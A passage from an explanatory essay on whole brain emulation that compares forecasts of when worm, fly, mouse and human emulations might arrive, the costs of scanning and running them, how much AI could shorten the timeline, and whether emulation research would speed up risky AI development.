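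In May 2026, an Allen Institute article gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and described human emulation as likely a few decades away. The article is about the report that Schons led, so it is hardly independent support for those estimates. It doesn't specify whether the model must learn.

Neuroscientists in general are much less optimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* The median respondent expected a worm emulation around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

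| Forecast | Small animals | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Zebrafish or fly, 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Allen Institute | Zebrafish and fly, 2029–2034 | No date | A few decades away |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (median) | Worm, about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |

The median neuroscientist therefore expects an emulated worm at about the time Schons expects an emulated human. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, but not much of the difference for worms. The survey was mainly about how brains store memories, so respondents may have pictured an emulation that keeps the original's memories, which is the fifth rung. That requirement adds little for a worm, which has few memories to keep.

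People who work on emulation know the newest tools better than most neuroscientists do, but few would have joined the field if they thought it hopeless. The record of worm forecasts supports the more cautious group, since Dalrymple was almost certain that a complete simulation would exist by 2020 and none did. Sandberg's 2014 median estimate for human emulation, 2064, falls between the two groups' forecasts.

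### After general AI, at least a year

The 2026 LessWrong memo that estimated what an emulation would cost to run also discusses how the forecasts would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. They think human emulation is decades away without AGI, and would probably arrive several years, not months, after AGI.

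The author broadly accepts Schons's dates but thinks they apply to a "frozen" model, one whose synapses never change. Such a model would meet the minimal standard in the 2025 report, but not Schons's own, which includes learning.

Suppose superintelligent AI existed tomorrow. According to the memo, it would make tracing neurons almost free and design much better experiments, but three physical stages would still have to follow one another:

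1. **Learn how neurons work and change (3–12 months).** Technicians grow neurons, stimulate them and measure what happens. With good computer simulations, two batches might be enough, one to find the rules and one to check them. Otherwise there might be three or four.
2. **Test the method on a mouse (2–4 months).** The team scans at least one mouse brain, runs the model and compares its behaviour with a real mouse's.
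3. **Scan a human brain (2–4 months).** Many machines prepare and image different pieces at once.

These figures add up to 7 to 20 months, less than the "several years" in the memo's summary. The longer estimate is believable only if some stages fail and have to be repeated, which seems likely. Six failed mouse trials of four months each would add two years. A team might also want to test a monkey before a human, and checking how a model learns over a year requires observing real animals for about as long.

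The learning rules are the most uncertain part. The memo argues that they must be quite accurate, because small chemical changes can noticeably affect a person. For example, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and lack of sleep disrupts their consolidation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might still think coherently but gradually change, somewhat like a person who takes a drug for years.

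To learn the rules by experiment, a laboratory would grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it after a set time and examine its molecules. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100 and destroy the neuron. A million measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million $5–10 billion. The human brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 genetically distinct types of neuron, so a million measurements would provide at least 1,000 for each type. That could be enough if each type follows the same rules in every setting, but it could be far too few if the rules depend on which other cells are nearby. Nobody has yet worked out the full rules for even one type.

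The memo's plan for the scan divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and uses expansion microscopy. Each block takes four or five days, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and dyes to spread. Imaging them all in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody has yet made to work at the required resolution. Imaging them in three months would take 64,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year.

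The memo's schedule leaves no separate time for building these machines, so the team would have to order them while the mouse tests were still running. At the memo's prices, the parts alone would cost $3–6 billion, and the team could discover afterwards that the microscopes recorded the wrong molecules. A cautious project would wait for the mouse results, which would add months or years.

The memo's author said in reply to a comment that the ideas were their own but that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written most of the appendices, which contain many of the detailed estimates. At least one of these estimates overstates the volume of gel 1,000-fold, because it gives the width of a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres. The mistake doesn't affect the schedule, but it is a reason to treat the other numbers as rough.

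### Could AI find a better way to scan?

The memo's schedule would change completely if AI invented a way to scan a living brain, or to image a preserved one without cutting it up. The memo treats this as unlikely. A scan has to capture petabytes of information, in details about 15 nanometres wide, from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Light scatters before it gets far into a living brain, and MRI is much too coarse. A newer X-ray method can image preserved tissue at a resolution better than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but only in pieces a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, and at its present speed it would take millions of years to image a human brain.

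A commenter on a related post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, is more hopeful about ultrasound. Ultrasound passes through the brain more easily than light does, and tiny bubbles in the blood can already make the vessels visible throughout the head. The commenter thinks that combining ultrasound with gene therapy could eventually show individual neurons throughout the brain.

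Such recordings would help to set a model's parameters, but single neurons are still far larger than synapses. The commenter expects the recordings to lead first to models that imitate a person for a certain number of seconds. Such a model would probably be a simulation, not an emulation. It might be useful long before anyone could build an emulation, but it wouldn't be evidence that an emulation was close.

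### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo's central estimate for running a human brain emulation is 20,000 H100 chips and $40,000 an hour, half its highest estimate. The central estimate assumes that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses to save memory, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model.

More chips would not make the emulation much faster than a person. The model updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, so at human speed each update must finish within 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each update has 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed, it has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculations. Adding chips could shorten the calculations, but it would raise the price, and beyond about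 100 times human speed a single message between chips would take up all the time for an update.

At five times human speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost about $8,000, still 40 times the memo's assumed hourly rate for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Companies that wanted cheap intellectual work would therefore have little reason to pay for an emulation.

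This affects the timeline, because a project that could take two years after AGI will take much longer if nobody funds it. The money would have to come from people who specifically want an emulation, for example to study disease or to revive someone whose brain has been preserved. Another commenter on the related post wants emulation for revival, and still expects most of the work to happen after AI brings major changes, if humanity survives them.

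### How far AI could shorten the chain

Suppose a project would take T years without AI, and that biology or the speed of machines fixes a share s of that time. If AI makes the rest k times faster, the project takes

T′ = T × (s + (1 − s)/k)

Schons's late 2040s are about 22 years away. The table shows what would happen to those 22 years under different assumptions.

| Share fixed by physical work | Rest 10 times faster | Rest instant |
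|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 8.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 12.1 years | 11 years |

So the share of the work that AI can't speed up matters more than how capable the AI is. In the memo's schedule, physical work takes up to 20 months, or less than 8% of 22 years. Schons seems to think the share is much larger. He expects AI to speed up some parts enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. He also expects delays because some of the skills take years of practice, the equipment is expensive, and using human tissue raises ethical issues. The memo's author says they basically agree with him, but their schedule implies that AI could remove most of the delay he expects.

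The chain's individual steps differ greatly in what AI can do for them:

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading | Almost all of it | Aligning and storing the images |
| Finding the rules of neurons | Choosing experiments, analysing results, improving simulations | Growing each batch of neurons, one to three months |
| Recording living brains | Interpreting the signals, designing sensors | Animal experiments, scattering of light |
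| Preparing and imaging tissue | Running robots, correcting distortions | Chemical preparation, building and running microscopes |
| Testing a mouse model | Finding errors | Observing how real mice behave and learn |
| Running the model | Writing more efficient software | Making enough memory chips |

Tracing is the step where AI could help most. By the memo's estimate, automatically tracing a human brain with an efficient method would take one H100 chip only 30 to 300 years and cost up to about $5 million. Thousands of chips could finish in days or weeks. PATHFINDER is still far from the accuracy this requires, but nothing in biology prevents better software from reaching it.

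Simulation might also let AI avoid some of the slow experiments, but at present it is a poor substitute. Researchers needed about 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite that receives a synapse, and the changes behind learning can take hours. The memo puts a simulated measurement at 1,000 to 10,000 times the cost of a real one. A simulation records every molecule at every moment, while a real experiment shows only the state at the end, so the author thinks each simulated measurement is worth 10 to 100 real ones. AI can't make a neuron grow much faster, but it could find far more efficient ways to simulate one. If it does, step one could shrink to a single batch of real neurons for checking the results.

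In 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics. This progress makes it easier to believe that AI could invent better methods for tracing neurons or fitting brain models. But mathematicians can test ideas without biological experiments, while researchers would need evidence from mice to learn whether a mouse emulation needs a certain receptor.

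Some forecasters expect AGI sooner than the memo's author does. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI could overtake the best human researchers within a few years. If that happened by the end of 2028, the memo's schedule would allow a human emulation by 2029 or 2030, before the date when Schons expects even a fly emulation to be certain. That is hard to believe, because it would require everything to work almost the first time and someone to spend around $10 billion immediately. Several years of failed trials and factory building would move the date to the mid-2030s, still more than a decade before Schons's estimate for a human.

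AI would still have to wait for experiments, however fast it could think. It could propose thousands of learning rules in the time it takes to grow one batch of neurons. Robots could test many of these rules at once, but they would not shorten the long experiments themselves.

### Whether partial results would feed AI first

Emulation research could also help AI advance. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that brain research would improve AI long before it produced an emulation, and that this would be dangerous.

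On the chain view, some features of the brain are much easier to measure and copy than others, so researchers will spend a long time able to emulate only parts of a brain. An AI developer could take a useful part, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn, and train ordinary machine learning software to do the rest. The result would not need to resemble a person, so the developer could finish much sooner than someone building an emulation. The post's author considers research harmful if it solves between 5% and 95% of the problems, and doubts that a secret project could get through that stage without leaks.

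Builders of emulations may need the same shortcut. According to the 2025 report, as quoted in the post, recordings of individual human neurons across the brain "will likely remain permanently out of reach". Machine learning could fill the gaps, but it is easier to train a model to be capable than to make it work as a human brain does. Each gap filled this way could therefore make the model a less accurate emulation, even as it becomes more capable.

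Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of this. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he writes that work toward emulation would necessarily reveal enough about the brain's learning algorithms to build brain-like AI, which somebody would presumably do before an emulation was ready. But he makes an exception for connectomics, which he thinks would help make AI safe.

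A commenter on the post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defends the same exception in more detail. They think the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of small studies are already investigating. A whole-brain map would add little to these studies, because it shows the connections at one moment and not how they change. But the commenter believes that innate drives such as compassion depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, and that scientists characterise only about ten of these groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a map could show which groups to study first. They hope for a basic human connectome around 2040, though it could take until 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult.

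The post's author replies that publishing a connectome would still make partial emulations easier to build. For example, somebody could take a model of a mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it as AI. Complete maps of the worm's and the fly's wiring partly support the commenter, since they have not revealed the rules for how synapses change. But an emulation may also require labelling the molecules involved in learning, and a mapping project that did this would be harder to defend on these grounds.

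The history of AI suggests that the danger is smaller than the post implies. The LessWrong memo lists about 20 major innovations in AI and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the artificial neural network and the 1989 convolutional network, which processes images. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. This average could miss the effect of a single important discovery. But even if each decade had a 20% chance of a discovery that saved five years, which the author considers generous, all of neuroscience would bring AGI forward by an expected one year per decade.

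If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will surpass human experts before brain research has time to contribute much. Partial emulations would matter far more if governments stopped AI development for decades, because brain research could then be one of the main remaining sources of new AI methods. One commenter would still fund emulation after such a ban, since anyone can check whether the project is succeeding by comparing an emulated mouse with a real one. The post's author answers that this kind of brain research is AI research, so a ban that exempted it would not really stop AI.
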